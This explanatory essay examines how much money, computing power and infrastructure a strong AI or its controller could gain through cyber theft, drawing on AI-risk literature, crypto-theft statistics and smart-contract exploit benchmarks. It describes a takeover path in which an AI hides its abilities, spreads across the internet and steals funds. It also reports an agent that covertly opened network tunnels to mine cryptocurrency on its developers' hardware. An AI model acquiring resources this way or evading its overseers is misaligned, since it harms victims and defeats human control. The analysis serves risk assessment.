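# Cyber theft and hijacking as a shortcut to money, compute and infrastructure

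## What would theft have to supply to someone who has a strong AI and little else?

An advanced AI system, or the people who control one, might use cyber theft and hijacking to acquire resources without earning them. The usual targets are money (especially cryptocurrency), the computing power that AI systems need to run, and the computers that operate power stations, waterworks and factories. Writers on AI risk have named theft as an option for well over a decade, usually in a line or two. Those brief mentions leave out how much there is to take, how much of it the thief could use, and for how long, which determine how useful theft would be.

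Here, a strong AI is a system that is better than the best human experts at the relevant tasks, above all breaking into computers. Its controller is the person or group whose orders it follows.

### The bootstrapping problem

A controller who runs a strong AI on a handful of rented machines has plenty of expert labour but little else. Running more copies requires specialised chips, which in turn require money, electricity and a building with cooling. Acting on the physical world requires machines or people. The controller could get all this honestly by selling the AI's work as a programmer, analyst or trader and spending the proceeds on growth. That may well succeed, but it is slow at the start, because the controller has to earn money before buying anything, and every step needs the consent of a customer, bank or chip supplier. Any of them can refuse, and all of them learn something about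 the controller.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), lists buying, renting, manufacturing and hacking as ways for an AI to get computing power, and investing, selling and stealing as ways to get money. He notes that making chips is slow and costs billions. He adds that less capable systems will find it harder to get, keep and use power, and so have more reason to cooperate with people. Getting, keeping and using power are separate tasks, and skill at hacking helps most directly with getting it.

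The economist Joshua Gans modelled the start-up difficulty in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). His AI has the goal of making paperclips, a stock example of a harmless aim that could lead an AI to seize everything. It starts with no special means of taking resources or protecting its own. Agents in the model differ in power, written *s*, and an AI that reaches power *s* can take everything held by agents with less. Reaching that level has a cost, *c*(*s*), so the AI must first rob the weak to get the resources it needs to rob the strong. It can start only if *c*(0) = 0, meaning that taking from the weakest agent costs nothing. If that holds, and the cost curve is smooth and meets one further condition, the AI ends up with all the resources.

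Computer intrusion makes the free first step fairly believable, since many machines and accounts are badly protected. The smoothness assumption, that no step is much harder than the one before, is more doubtful. It goes together with the assumption that whatever the AI takes adds directly to its power. Outside the model, stolen money still has to be turned into chips, and someone may take it back.

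### From motive to means

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous without special precautions, because its goal would give it reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he wrote that where others hold resources, such systems will be motivated to take them by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, call these arguments intuitively compelling but mainly philosophical. They are also claims about what a system would have reason to do, and a reason to steal is not evidence that stealing would work.

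In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six tasks at which an AI might excel enough to have what he called a superpower: amplifying its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He wrote that an AI could use hacking to take computing power over the internet, break out of a computer on which its makers had confined it, steal money, and hijack infrastructure or military robots.

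Bostrom defines "superpower" in relative terms, and his standard varies by skill. A hacking superpower requires skill that is high compared with that of other agents, including security experts. For intelligence amplification, technology research and economic productivity, the AI must substantially exceed the rest of civilisation combined. *Superintelligence 8*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, applies this stricter standard to all six superpowers, which makes a hacking superpower sound rarer than his wording requires. An AI could meet the lower standard well before it outclassed humanity at everything else, and could fall below it again once defenders had comparable systems.

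Bostrom then sketched how a takeover might happen. Researchers build a "seed AI" that improves itself until it far surpasses people. It starts preparing in secret only after reaching that point, and stays hidden until it is strong enough not to need secrecy. During this covert phase, it might spread over the internet to gain hardware, and raise funds, lawfully or not, to buy computing power and data. To act in the physical world, it could hack into robotic equipment and automated laboratories and take control of them, persuade people to carry out tasks for it, or pay for services with money acquired online.

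In Bostrom's account, an AI's decisive strength comes from technology it invents and physical infrastructure it builds for itself, and theft is a means of getting to that point. He thought that hijacking financial markets or existing weapons might be needlessly slow by comparison. He noted that cloud computing, electronic payment and digitised assets could let an AI acquire things at digital speed, though better security might make that harder. But he doubted that these developments would change the outcome, since one compliant human helper would probably be enough to get construction started.

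That last step depends heavily on inventions on the order of molecular manufacturing. Without them, an AI that is superb at intrusion but only good at science would depend far more on the money, chips and infrastructure it could steal and hold. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, shows how important this point is. One premise it draws from the book is that a seed superintelligence has the cognitive *and physical* means to bring any resources on earth under its control.

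In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed the step from intelligence to power. Bostrom had pointed to the comparatively small growth in brain size that brought humans a spectacular gain in power. Davis replied that the much larger growth before humans appeared had brought no such gain, and he wondered whether a supercomputer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. His objection to the general inference is fair, but it leaves open how much one particular skill, breaking into computers, would yield in a world that keeps its money on them.

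In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that even AIs of roughly human ability would be dangerous if they quickly came to rival humanity in numbers and resources. He compares them to a huge, growing population of skilled people on another planet who attack civilisation using only the internet. But every one of those AIs needs hardware to run on, so they would have to get more hardware before their numbers could grow.

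### A human thief or a machine thief

The thief could be a person using an AI or the AI itself. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm and the system may work exactly as designed, from misalignment, in which the AI pursues goals people did not intend. They add that many real risks involve both.

What theft would have to supply depends on whether a person controls the AI or it acts on its own. A human controller has a body and a legal identity, so they can sign a lease, hire staff or plug in a server, but the police can also arrest them. An AI acting on its own can't be arrested and may exist in many copies, but it has no passport to show a bank. Money is useful to both, but the AI needs hardware first because it can't keep running without computing power.

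There are already small precedents for an AI taking resources on its own initiative. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) recounts how researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened covert network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. Mining earns new coins in return for doing computation for the network, so the agent was using its developers' hardware to make money. The paper also describes a hypothetical mixed case, in which an operator tells an agent to increase its holdings however it sees fit and the agent chooses to set up a pyramid scheme.

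### What a thief would be taking

A cryptocurrency such as bitcoin is a shared ledger of who may spend what. Many computers around the world keep copies of it, and anyone may read it. The ledger lists amounts against addresses, which are strings of characters with no name attached. Each address has a private key, a very large secret number. To make a payment, the holder uses the key to sign a message that moves a given sum from one address to another. The computers check that the signature is valid and that the address has the funds, then agree on the new entry, which completes the payment. They do not check who used the key, so a thief needs only the key itself or a way to get its owner to sign the wrong message.

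A bank keeps its ledger private, must know who its customers are, and can stop a payment, freeze an account and often reverse a mistake. Marino and Juels explain that nobody can generally do any of this on a blockchain, because the designers set out to avoid a central authority. However, exchanges, the businesses that swap cryptocurrency for ordinary money, often have to identify their customers. The issuers of stablecoins, tokens pegged to a currency such as the dollar, can also freeze their coins at a given address. Marino and Juels regard both controls as real but imperfect. Even when nobody can undo a thief's transfer, anyone can watch where the coins go next.

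Cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out machines in their data centres. A customer opens an account, gives a means of payment and starts as many machines as the account allows, typically paying by the hour or second. Access depends on credentials, including API keys, which are secret codes that let software use a paid service at the account owner's expense. Someone who steals these credentials can use the machines while the victim is billed, but the hardware stays with the provider, who can switch it off.

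A botnet is a collection of compromised devices, such as home routers, cameras and office computers, that one operator controls remotely without the owners' knowledge. The owners pay for the electricity. A botnet is very different from a data centre because it consists of many small machines scattered across ordinary internet connections.

Industrial control systems are the computers that run physical processes. Sensors report a pressure or a voltage, small dedicated computers open valves and breakers in response, and operators watch from a control room. An intruder may be able to send commands or block the operators' commands, but can't move the plant, and its staff can still reach the equipment in person.

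### Four tests for a stolen asset

Coins, chips and valves are hard to compare directly. Four tests make it possible: size, convertibility, holding time and secrecy.

Whether theft can supply enough depends on the plan, and plans differ enormously in what they require. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) considers one of the most demanding, in which a single agent secures a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. In that scenario, the agent must either consolidate its position, for instance by controlling most of the world's computing resources, or become able to expand its lead exponentially by upgrading its own physical infrastructure. AI copies that only have to pay for their own hardware need much less. METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, at first expected a shortage of revenue to hold such copies back,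 but changed its mind. It calculated that 5% of the market in business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals impersonate a colleague or supplier to divert a payment, would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR saw no decisive barrier to the copies growing to the equivalent of thousands or millions of humans. The 5% is an assumption, though, and the copies would have to compete with existing criminals and evade police to get it.

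Theft helps an AI only if it can use what it steals or convert it into something it needs. Laszlo (2020), writing on a mailing list for network operators, pointed out that stolen data has little value until the thief blackmails the victim or finds a buyer. Both take skills beyond hacking, and both mean dealing with people who know they are dealing with a thief. In his view, Bitcoin changed this because a thief who finds the right data on a machine already has the money. He is right about turning access into money, but turning that money into chips still requires other people to sell and deliver them. Hijacked computing power requires neither conversion, which makes it very attractive to an AI.

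Holding time is how long the thief keeps control before the owner, an issuer or the police take the asset back. A thief needs to hold stolen money only until it is spent, but a computing job that runs for three months needs three months of undisturbed use. Keeping control also takes maintenance. *Crime is boring*, a Cambridge study that draws on interviews with people who run criminal infrastructure and on messages from forums and chat channels, describes running botnets and hosting illicit services as tedious work, little different from legitimate system administration. A strong AI could do this work cheaply and without getting bored, but the owner of a hijacked cloud account could still notice the charges on the bill.

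The theft would have to avoid revealing who runs the AI, and perhaps that a strong AI exists at all. Bostrom's covert phase depends entirely on this secrecy, which is harder to keep when the theft is large. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one reader worried about a trading AI that gathered trillions of dollars, and another answered that the world would shut the stock markets before it let a single actor become so dominant. The exchange is casual, but the difficulty is real, because a theft large enough to change the balance of power is also large enough for governments and companies to organise against it.

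### Gross and usable take

When the asset is money, the gap between the gross take and the usable take matters most. The gross take is the market value of the stolen assets at the time of the theft. The usable take is what the thief can spend after freezes, seizures, fees, price falls and delay.

| What happens | Loss | Left |
|---|---|---|
| The thief takes coins worth $1,000 million | – | $1,000 million |
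| A stablecoin issuer freezes part of the haul | $150 million | $850 million |
| Exchanges and police seize some more | $100 million | $750 million |
| The price falls by a fifth before the thief can sell | $150 million | $600 million |
| Middlemen keep a tenth | $60 million | $540 million |

The usable amount is $540 million, a little over half of the $1 billion stolen. If the thief can bring it out evenly over eighteen months, $180 million, or 18% of the original total, is available after six months. A controller who needed $500 million of chips within those six months could not pay for them, despite having stolen twice that amount.

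## How much money can be stolen at once, and has AI raised the amount?

A theft of $1 billion, the size used in the worked example, is very rare. In *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again*, Garcia (2025) called the February 2025 theft of about $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit the biggest crypto hack in history. Most thieves get far less, but yearly totals don't show this because a few enormous thefts make up most of the money in nearly every year.

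### The record to the end of 2025

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency for governments and businesses, publishes the most widely quoted annual figures and counted more than $3.4 billion stolen in 2025. Crowdfund Insider's *North Korea Drives $2B Crypto Theft Year, Pushing All-Time Total to $6.75B* quotes its finding that the three largest hacks made up 69% of the losses from services, meaning exchanges and other businesses that hold or handle people's coins. North Korean hackers took at least $2.02 billion, 51% more than in 2024, with far fewer attacks. The 69% excludes thefts from personal wallets, which Garcia puts at 158,000 in 2025, roughly three times as many as in 2022.

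Chainalysis counted $3.3 billion stolen in 2021 and $3.8 billion in 2022, according to OCCRP's *$3.8 Billion in Crypto Stolen Last Year, Mostly by North Korea* (2023). Thieves therefore took more in 2022, before AI systems could carry out an attack on their own, than in 2025. The comparison is rough, because dollar totals move with coin prices and a single theft, like the one from Bybit, can account for two-fifths of a year's total. Still, if AI had multiplied what thieves could take, one would expect some sign of it in these totals, and none appears through the end of 2025.

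### Three counts of the same six months

Crypto hacks became much more frequent in 2026. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) lists 207 hacks between January and June, the most the tracing company has recorded in any half-year, with losses of $972 million. The security company Blockaid counted 212 hacks and more than $1.1 billion in losses, according to The Defiant's *Crypto Hacks Hit Record 212 Incidents in H1 2026* (2026). Sypalo and Syrotin's *Crypto Hacks H1 2026* (2026) uses records from Global Ledger, another tracing company, and reports 224 hacks and $1.32 billion in losses.

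| Counter | Hacks, first half of 2026 | Losses | Linked to North Korea | Hacks in 2025, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM Labs | 207 | $972 million | $643 million (66%) | 83 in the first half |
| Blockaid, in The Defiant | 212 | over $1.1 billion | $609 million (55%) | under a third as many in the whole year |
| Global Ledger, in Sypalo and Syrotin | 224 | $1.32 billion | $600 million (45%) | 119 in the first half |

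The three companies link similar sums to North Korea, so their disagreement must be about thefts by others. Most of the gap between TRM and Global Ledger comes from one phishing theft of about $282 million, in which a thief tricked the owner of a personal wallet. Global Ledger includes this theft, but TRM counts only hacks and exploits, not phishing or fraud. Without its fourteen phishing cases, which averaged $20.6 million each, Global Ledger's figures drop to 210 hacks and about $1.03 billion, close to TRM's result.

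TRM and Blockaid value the April theft from Drift, a trading platform, at $285 million, while Global Ledger values it at $271 million, presumably because it priced the coins differently. Blockaid's comparison with 2025 covers only what it calls high-threshold exploits. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) credits the figures of 207 hacks and $972 million to a different company, Immunefi. Two independent counts are unlikely to agree on both numbers, so one probably relied on the other, which would mean the match doesn't confirm the figures.

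The median hack in TRM's data for the first half of 2026 cost the victim about $219,000, and the mean was $4.7 million. Another 207 hacks of the median size would have added about $45 million to the half-year's losses, less than a sixth of the amount stolen in the Drift hack alone. A large rise in the number of hacks can therefore leave the total almost unchanged. TRM's total fell by more than half from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025, because no hack in the first half of 2026 was as large as Bybit. Without Bybit, the 2025 figure would be roughly $850 million, slightly below the 2026 figure.

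The third quarter of 2026 shows the same pattern. The security company CertiK counted 247 incidents and $1.26 billion in losses, according to Investimenti Magazine's *Cripto* (2026). Its competitor Hacken counted only 107 incidents but $1.18 billion in losses, according to iProUP's *El mercado cripto sufrió más de 100 ataques en 3 meses* (2026). Hacken's total was therefore about 94% of CertiK's, with fewer than half as many incidents. Four thefts made up roughly 80% of Hacken's total, and the largest was $387 million from the exchange Bitget. Thanh Niên's *Thị trường tiền số thiệt hại 1,26 tỉ USD trong quý 3* (2026) gives CertiK's total for the year to the end of September as $2.68 billion, which is close to the pace of 2022 and 2025. All these counts end before the October theft from Binance.

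### What limits a single theft

Someone who breaks into a company's computers doesn't automatically get all of its money. Each private key controls particular addresses, and a thief can take only what the compromised system is able to move before somebody stops it. Let *B* be the balance within reach, *L* the most that the system lets out per hour, and *T* the number of hours until the owner intervenes. Then

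gross take ≤ min(*B*, *L* × *T*).

Suppose a wallet holds $400 million, its software limits withdrawals to $20 million an hour, and the staff notice the theft after three hours. The thief gets $60 million. Without the limit, the thief can take the whole $400 million within minutes.

Exchanges lower *B* by keeping only some of their coins in hot wallets, which are connected to the internet so that customers can withdraw quickly. They keep the rest in offline storage, with the keys on devices with no network connection. The Bitget thieves stole from hot wallets, using a flaw in another company's security product to forge internal credentials.

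Approval rules require several people or machines to sign before a large sum can move, so a thief who has one key still has to steal the other keys or deceive their holders. This protection depends on the signers. Bloomberg's *AI-hacking threat pushes $130 billion crypto sector to the brink* recounts how hackers spent months posing as a trading firm and getting to know contributors to the Drift project, then tricked employees into authorising malicious transactions. With those approvals, they emptied the platform in under twelve minutes. A thief has less to do when one signer is enough. KelpDAO, a staking platform where people lock up coins to earn rewards, used a bridge (software that connects different blockchains) on which a single outside verifier could approve transfers. Attackers compromised that verifier and KelpDAO lost $292 million, though this was only a little over a quarter of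 the value it held.

Transfer limits lower *L*, and monitoring lowers *T*. In the first half of 2026, a dishonest operator on the THORChain network rebuilt one of its private keys. Automatic checks detected that the reserves no longer added up and halted trading within minutes, and the loss stopped at $10.7 million. Many projects still have no circuit breakers, which pause or limit transfers above a set size. Bloomberg reports that Yuan Han Li, a partner at the investment firm Blockchain Capital, wants far more projects to install them.

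These controls matter most where large balances are held. TRM found that thefts of keys and signing systems, and other operational failures, made up about 15% of incidents but 76% of the money stolen. The average loss was roughly $24 million per incident, compared with about $1.3 million for all other incidents. Blockaid attributes a similar share of the money, 74%, to this category. A thief looking for a large sum would target the people and machines that approve payments.

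The amount a thief can take also depends on timing, because balances rise and fall. In January 2026 a thief exploited a flaw in an old contract from a project called Truebit and took 8,535 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, worth $26 million. Protos' *Legacy DeFi platforms lose $27M as hacking spree continues into 2026* (2026) notes that the same contract had once held almost 44,000 ether. The flaw had been there since the contract launched nearly five years earlier, so a thief who found it when the balance was that high could have taken about five times as much ether.

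### The Bangladesh Bank theft

Banks hold far more money than cryptocurrency exchanges do, and thieves have tried to steal it in much the same way. In February 2016, hackers broke into the systems of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, and used its credentials on SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. They sent 35 false instructions to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh Bank had an account. Together the instructions would have moved close to $1 billion.

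Five of the thirty-five transfer instructions went through, sending $81 million to the Philippines and $20 million to Sri Lanka, a total of $101 million. The New York bank blocked the other thirty, worth $850 million, after a misspelled instruction raised suspicion. Bangladesh Bank recovered the money sent to Sri Lanka, but by 2025 it had recovered only about $15 million from the Philippines. The missing $66 million is about 7% of what the thieves tried to take.

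On a blockchain, every one of those payments would have gone through, because the thieves had the equivalent of a valid signature and sufficient funds, and no one would have checked the instructions for misspellings. In the banking system, several institutions handled the money along the way, and each could hold, query or return it.

An AI wouldn't have misspelled anything and might have got more than the hackers did, but it wouldn't necessarily have got the full billion. The size and number of the payments, and the unfamiliar recipients, would still have been odd, and a single doubtful clerk at any of the banks involved could still have delayed them. The thieves also needed accounts in somebody's name at a bank willing to pay out. The $66 million shows that these defences can fail badly once money has left the system, but they are still much stronger than anything that protects a hot wallet.

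Blockchain thefts can sometimes be reversed. In the third quarter of 2026, a thief took $120 million from Tectonic, a lending service on the Cronos blockchain. The chain's operators reversed 114 minutes of its history and undid transactions linked to about $111 million. This requires operators who can agree quickly and are willing to cancel everyone else's transactions as well.

### Anthropic's smart-contract experiment

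The best public evidence on how much an AI could steal by itself concerns smart contracts. These are blockchain programs that hold or move money according to fixed rules, without anyone approving each payment. They run most of decentralised finance, or DeFi, where people trade, lend and borrow without a bank or broker. The code is often public and the balances always are, so researchers can exploit a flaw on a private copy of the blockchain and measure how much money a thief could take.

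In December 2025, Anthropic published a study in which Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested AI agents on 405 smart contracts that real thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, they copied the blockchain as it stood at a chosen moment and gave an agent an hour to find a flaw and write a working attack. An attempt succeeded if the agent ended with at least 0.1 ether or 0.1 BNB more than it started with, depending on the blockchain. Ten models each had eight tries at every contract. Together they exploited 207 of the 405, for $550.1 million in simulated takings.

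That headline figure may overstate what the models can do, because many of the thefts took place before the models' training data ended, and a model could have read about an attack before being asked to reproduce it. The researchers therefore looked separately at contracts robbed after the cut-off dates, which were March 2025 for most of the models and June 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5. Three models exploited 19 of these contracts, or 56%, for at most $4.6 million.

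Two flaws accounted for 92% of that sum, and the other seventeen together for about $370,000. The study also reports that the amount taken from the 2025 contracts had doubled every 1.3 months over the previous year, from about $5,000 to $4.6 million. Because so much of the money was in two contracts, the growth rate depends heavily on when a model first cracked them. The researchers expect the doubling to level off.

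The researchers conclude that AI agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025 autonomously. That share measures the number of attacks, not the amount stolen. Before testing, the researchers also removed cases that relied on stolen keys or on deceiving people, because their agents could not carry out such attacks. Those cases account for most of the actual losses. The $4.6 million is a little over 0.1% of what Chainalysis counted as stolen in 2025.

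One result suggests that skill can raise the amount taken from a given flaw. On a contract called FPC, GPT-5 made $1.12 million while Opus 4.5 made $3.5 million, because Opus 4.5 drained every pool of money that the flaw affected. Otherwise, the takings depended mainly on how much the contract held at the time. Across 48 contracts, the complexity of the code had almost no relationship to the amount lost. A more capable agent can exploit more contracts and empty them more thoroughly, but the amount they hold limits what it can take.

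#### Searching for flaws nobody had found

All 405 contracts were known to be vulnerable, so the researchers could not measure profit, because a real thief also has to pay to search contracts without flaws. To measure this, Xiao and colleagues started with the 9.4 million contracts deployed on one blockchain between April and October 2025. They kept the 2,849 that handled a standard kind of token, had recent trades and published code, and had at least $1,000 available in markets where a thief could sell.

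Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each searched all of them once. Each found two previously unknown flaws, and the simulated attacks brought in $3,694. The costs for GPT-5, the cheaper model, were as follows.

| GPT-5's search of 2,849 contracts | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue from two flaws | $3,694 |
| Cost of running the model | $3,476 |
| Profit | $218 |
| Cost per contract searched | $1.22 |
| Cost per flaw found | $1,738 |

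Both flaws were real. Someone else drained about $1,000 from one contract four days after the agent found its flaw, and an anonymous volunteer rescued the money in the other.

A profit of $218 is tiny, but the study found that the amount of text a model had to process to produce a successful attack fell by about 70% over four generations of Claude models. If the cost of the search fell by the same proportion, the profit would rise to around $2,660. Even if the search were free, the profit would be only $3,694. Cheaper models raise the thief's margin and make it worthwhile to search contracts too small to interest a human expert. Stealing larger sums would require more flawed contracts, or contracts holding more money.

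#### What simulated revenue leaves out

In the simulation, no defender paused the contract and no rival exploited it before the agent did. On a live blockchain, automated programs watch for profitable transactions and copy them. Such bots repeated the attack after the Truebit theft. A thief who finds a flaw may have to share the proceeds with these bots, or they may take the money first.

The agents also began each test with a million coins. At the price implied by the Truebit theft, a million ether is worth about $3 billion, which a real thief is unlikely to have. DeFi's flash loans reduce this advantage, because they let anyone borrow a large sum without collateral if they repay it within the same transaction. But an attack that needs capital for longer would be much easier in the simulation than in reality.

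The revenue figures are also gross, measured when the coins arrive and before any laundering or freezing. The running costs cover only the model, not the labour of the people who built the system around it.

### Harder tests

Other researchers have found agents much less capable when the attack takes several steps. In *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, Park and Gleason, two engineers at the investment firm a16z crypto, chose twenty past Ethereum thefts in which the thief had distorted a price to borrow or trade at a false value. They gave each case to an agent running GPT-5.4 and counted any profit above $100 as a success.

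The agent succeeded in ten cases, but it had looked up the original thief's transaction and used it as a model. When Park and Gleason cut off its access to later records, it succeeded in only two of twenty. They then gave it written guidance drawn from the same thefts used in the test, and it succeeded in fourteen. In every failed case, the agent correctly identified the flaw but then missed a step in the attack, or wrongly calculated that the attack wouldn't pay and gave up.

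*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) gives an even lower figure. It tested five agents on 22 real incidents, with six hours for each attempt, and none of the 110 attempts produced a profitable attack. The best agent had scored 61.1% on EVMBench, an earlier test with simpler, selected tasks. The agents spent most of their time reading code and failed to link the borrowing, approvals and trades that a profitable attack needed.

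Several things probably explain the gap between these results and Anthropic's 207 out of 405. Anthropic counted a contract as exploited if any of ten models succeeded in any of eight tries, and the flaws in its contracts ranged from trivial to difficult. Models may also have remembered some of the older attacks. The search of new contracts is the clearest evidence that an AI can steal from a contract by itself, because there was no earlier attack to remember or look up, but its takings were also the smallest.

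These success rates are probably out of date. Park and Gleason ran their tests before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it withheld from wide release because of its hacking ability. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that Anthropic would not say whether it had repeated the smart-contract experiment with that model. Newer tests are broader. *CyberChainBench* (2026) covers 541 incidents on nine blockchains, and includes contracts whose owners never published readable code, which Anthropic's search of new contracts had excluded. Stronger models would no doubt do better on all of these tests, but the contracts would still hold the same amount of money.

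### Did AI cause the rise in small hacks?

Many investigators think AI is behind the surge in hacks in 2026. More than half a dozen security researchers told Bloomberg that they infer AI use from how sophisticated an attack is, what methods it used and how hard the target would have been to find. They also saw the abrupt rise in thefts as a clear sign of AI use. Aneirin Flynn, who runs the security company Failsafe, said hackers used to take months to find a weakness and now take days or even hours.

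Citing the rise as evidence of AI use is circular, because AI use is the proposed explanation for the rise. Judging by sophistication is also risky, because a skilled team of people can produce a sophisticated attack without AI. Direct evidence, such as a seized computer, a confession, or an AI company's records of what a thief asked its model to do, would settle the question. None of the public claims about the small hacks of 2026 rests on such evidence.

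There is decent circumstantial evidence, though. Thieves have been going through old, neglected code, which is tedious for a person but easy to automate. Three well-known projects from the boom of 2020 to 2022 lost money this way in December 2025, as did Truebit in January. BeInCrypto's *AI Pipelines Give Attackers Structural Advantage Over Crypto Defenders, Chainalysis Says* quotes Chainalysis's finding that the Truebit thief had stolen 5 ether from another project twelve days earlier and was searching methodically from small targets up to large ones. AI can certainly find flaws of this kind. Finance.ua's *Експерти* (2026) describes how a security engineer, Taylor Hornby, used an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 to find a critical flaw in the cryptocurrency Zcash that had gone unnoticed for about four years. Hornby was working to protect Zcash, and the developers fixed the flaw.

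An interviewee in DL News' *Crypto hack with AI stand to make millions of dollars* says attackers can profit from targets too small for defenders to justify the same effort in protecting them. At $1.22 a contract, a thief can afford to check thousands of contracts holding a few thousand dollars each. This would produce roughly the pattern TRM saw in the first half of 2026, when smart-contract exploits made up 125 of the 207 hacks but accounted for little of the stolen money.

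Explanations other than AI also fit these facts. TRM itself attributes the rising number of incidents to the growing number of protocols, tokens and contracts that thieves can attack. Thieves have also used automated scanning tools without AI models for years, and once an attack on old code becomes public, others can copy it. A few busy thieves could account for many of the incidents, as the Truebit case suggests.

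Part of the increase may also come from more complete counting. Global Ledger's number of hacks rose by 88% from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, and TRM's rose by 149%. Blockaid found more than three times as many in six months as in the whole of the previous year. All three agree that the increase was real, but their estimates of its size differ by more than a factor of two. Small incidents are the easiest to miss in one year and catch in the next. Global Ledger also found that the average time before a hack became public fell from 37 hours to 18, so people were watching more closely.

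The amount of money in DeFi fell by more than $20 billion in the early months of 2026, partly because prices were weak, according to PYMNTS's *Security Chief Warns of AI's Outsized Threat to DeFi*. Growth in the amount available to steal is therefore a poor explanation for the increase in theft.

AI has probably increased the number of small hacks, but nobody has measured by how much. TRM counted 124 more hacks in the first half of 2026 than in the same period a year earlier. If AI had caused all 124 and each had been of median size, they would have brought in about $27 million, less than 3% of the half-year's losses.

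The sums linked to AI would be much larger if it helped with the big thefts. Nick Carlsen, a former FBI analyst who now investigates North Korean thefts for TRM, told Bloomberg that he strongly suspects the hackers used AI to engineer the attacks on Drift and KelpDAO, because they did things North Korea had never done before. He may well be right about the planning, but the Drift theft also depended on months of cultivating people. The two thefts together took about $577 million, less than half of what North Korean hackers had stolen from Bybit fourteen months earlier.

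## How much of the stolen money can the thief spend?

On the evening of 29 October 2026, hackers took more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. That was more than all crypto thieves together had taken in 2022 or in 2025. The FBI blames TraderTraitor, the North Korean group it also holds responsible for the Bybit theft. Several tracing companies have publicly followed the coins ever since, so this is an unusually good case for seeing how a thief's initial take shrinks.

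### The theft from Binance

The hackers spent months getting in. According to The Block's summary of Binance's account, they used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and the exchange's compromised internal AI tooling to reach the systems that sign payments from its wallets. Binance at first pointed to one engineer's laptop, then found other points of entry. CBS News' *$6.3 billion Binance hack was likely work of North Korea* quotes Binance's statement that it had found no sign of a leaked private key. The thieves didn't need one because they could submit withdrawals that Binance's systems would sign.

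TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026) reports that once the thieves had that access, they took about $6.36 billion across ten blockchains, most of it in about 20 minutes. In the formula for a single theft, the balance within reach was very large and no withdrawal limit slowed the thieves much. Kok Tin Gan, who runs the security company NyxLab, questioned why Binance had no stronger approval controls, because it looked to him as though a single signature had given the thieves permanent access to a hot wallet.

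Published totals run from $6.3 billion to $6.43 billion, a spread of about 2%. Binance counts $6.34 billion, TRM $6.36 billion and Elliptic, another tracing company, $6.43 billion, while news reports often round down. Elliptic's count covers eleven blockchains and about four hours of withdrawals, according to Voice of America's *КНДР конвертувала у біткоїни понад $200 млн викраденої з біржі Binance криптовалюти*, which may explain why it is the highest. The companies may also have priced the coins at slightly different moments.

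### Freezes, seizures and returns

When the issuer of a stablecoin blocks stolen tokens, the thief still has the key to the address but can no longer move the tokens. Tether blocked $971 million of its dollar token, USDT, 37 minutes after the main sweep of Binance's wallets. Circle blocked $823 million of its token, USDC, three minutes later. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) gives these times, citing TRM. More freezes followed within hours.

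| Date | Event | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October | Tether and Circle block tokens within 40 minutes of the main sweep | $1.8 billion |
| 30 October | TRM counts the freezes by all issuers and networks | about $2.7 billion |
| 1 November | Elliptic reports the funds it has verified as frozen or seized | $2.85 billion |
| 12 November | The FBI announces a seizure | over $1.2 billion |
| 23 November | US prosecutors ask a court for ownership of stolen USDC | over $1.1 billion |
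| 23 November | The US government counts everything frozen, seized or returned with its help | over $2.9 billion |
| 2 December | Binance announces the first return of stolen assets | $27.8 million |

These amounts can't be added together because the FBI's seizure in November came out of money that companies had already frozen. Hindustan Times' *FBI seizes $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance* (2026) reports that the Justice Department had obtained a court's permission to seize or restrain that part of the total. The US Department of Justice's action of 23 November, announced in *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026), is a civil forfeiture claim. If the court agrees, the government becomes the legal owner of the coins and can return them to the victim.

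Even with a court order, Circle can't move the blocked tokens. According to Coin Insider's *DOJ Seeks $1.1B USDC Forfeiture Linked to Binance Hack*, it has agreed to issue the same amount of new USDC to the government instead. BitGo, which issues a smaller dollar token called USD1, can move its coins without the holder's key. According to Jeong's *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost*, it transferred $27.8 million from a hacker's wallet to Binance this way in December. Binance described that transfer as the first, but the German website Aktiencheck, in *Binance* (2026), repeats a claim that $32 million had already come back by 20 November. Either figure is about half a percent of the $6.3 billion loss.

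On 2 December, Binance's co-chief executive Richard Teng put the frozen amount at between $2.7 billion and $3 billion, according to Financial Watch's *Binance CEO Teng Apologises for $6.3 Billion October Hack* (2026). That is 42% to 47% of Elliptic's total. A thief loses the money as soon as the issuer freezes it, even if the owner never gets it back. Recovering it still matters a great deal to Binance, which had replaced its customers' coins at its own expense.

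### Coins with an issuer and coins without one

Bitcoin and ether have no issuer who could block them. Elliptic estimates that stablecoins made up 54% of the stolen assets, or about $3.47 billion, but 94% of the $2.85 billion frozen or seized.

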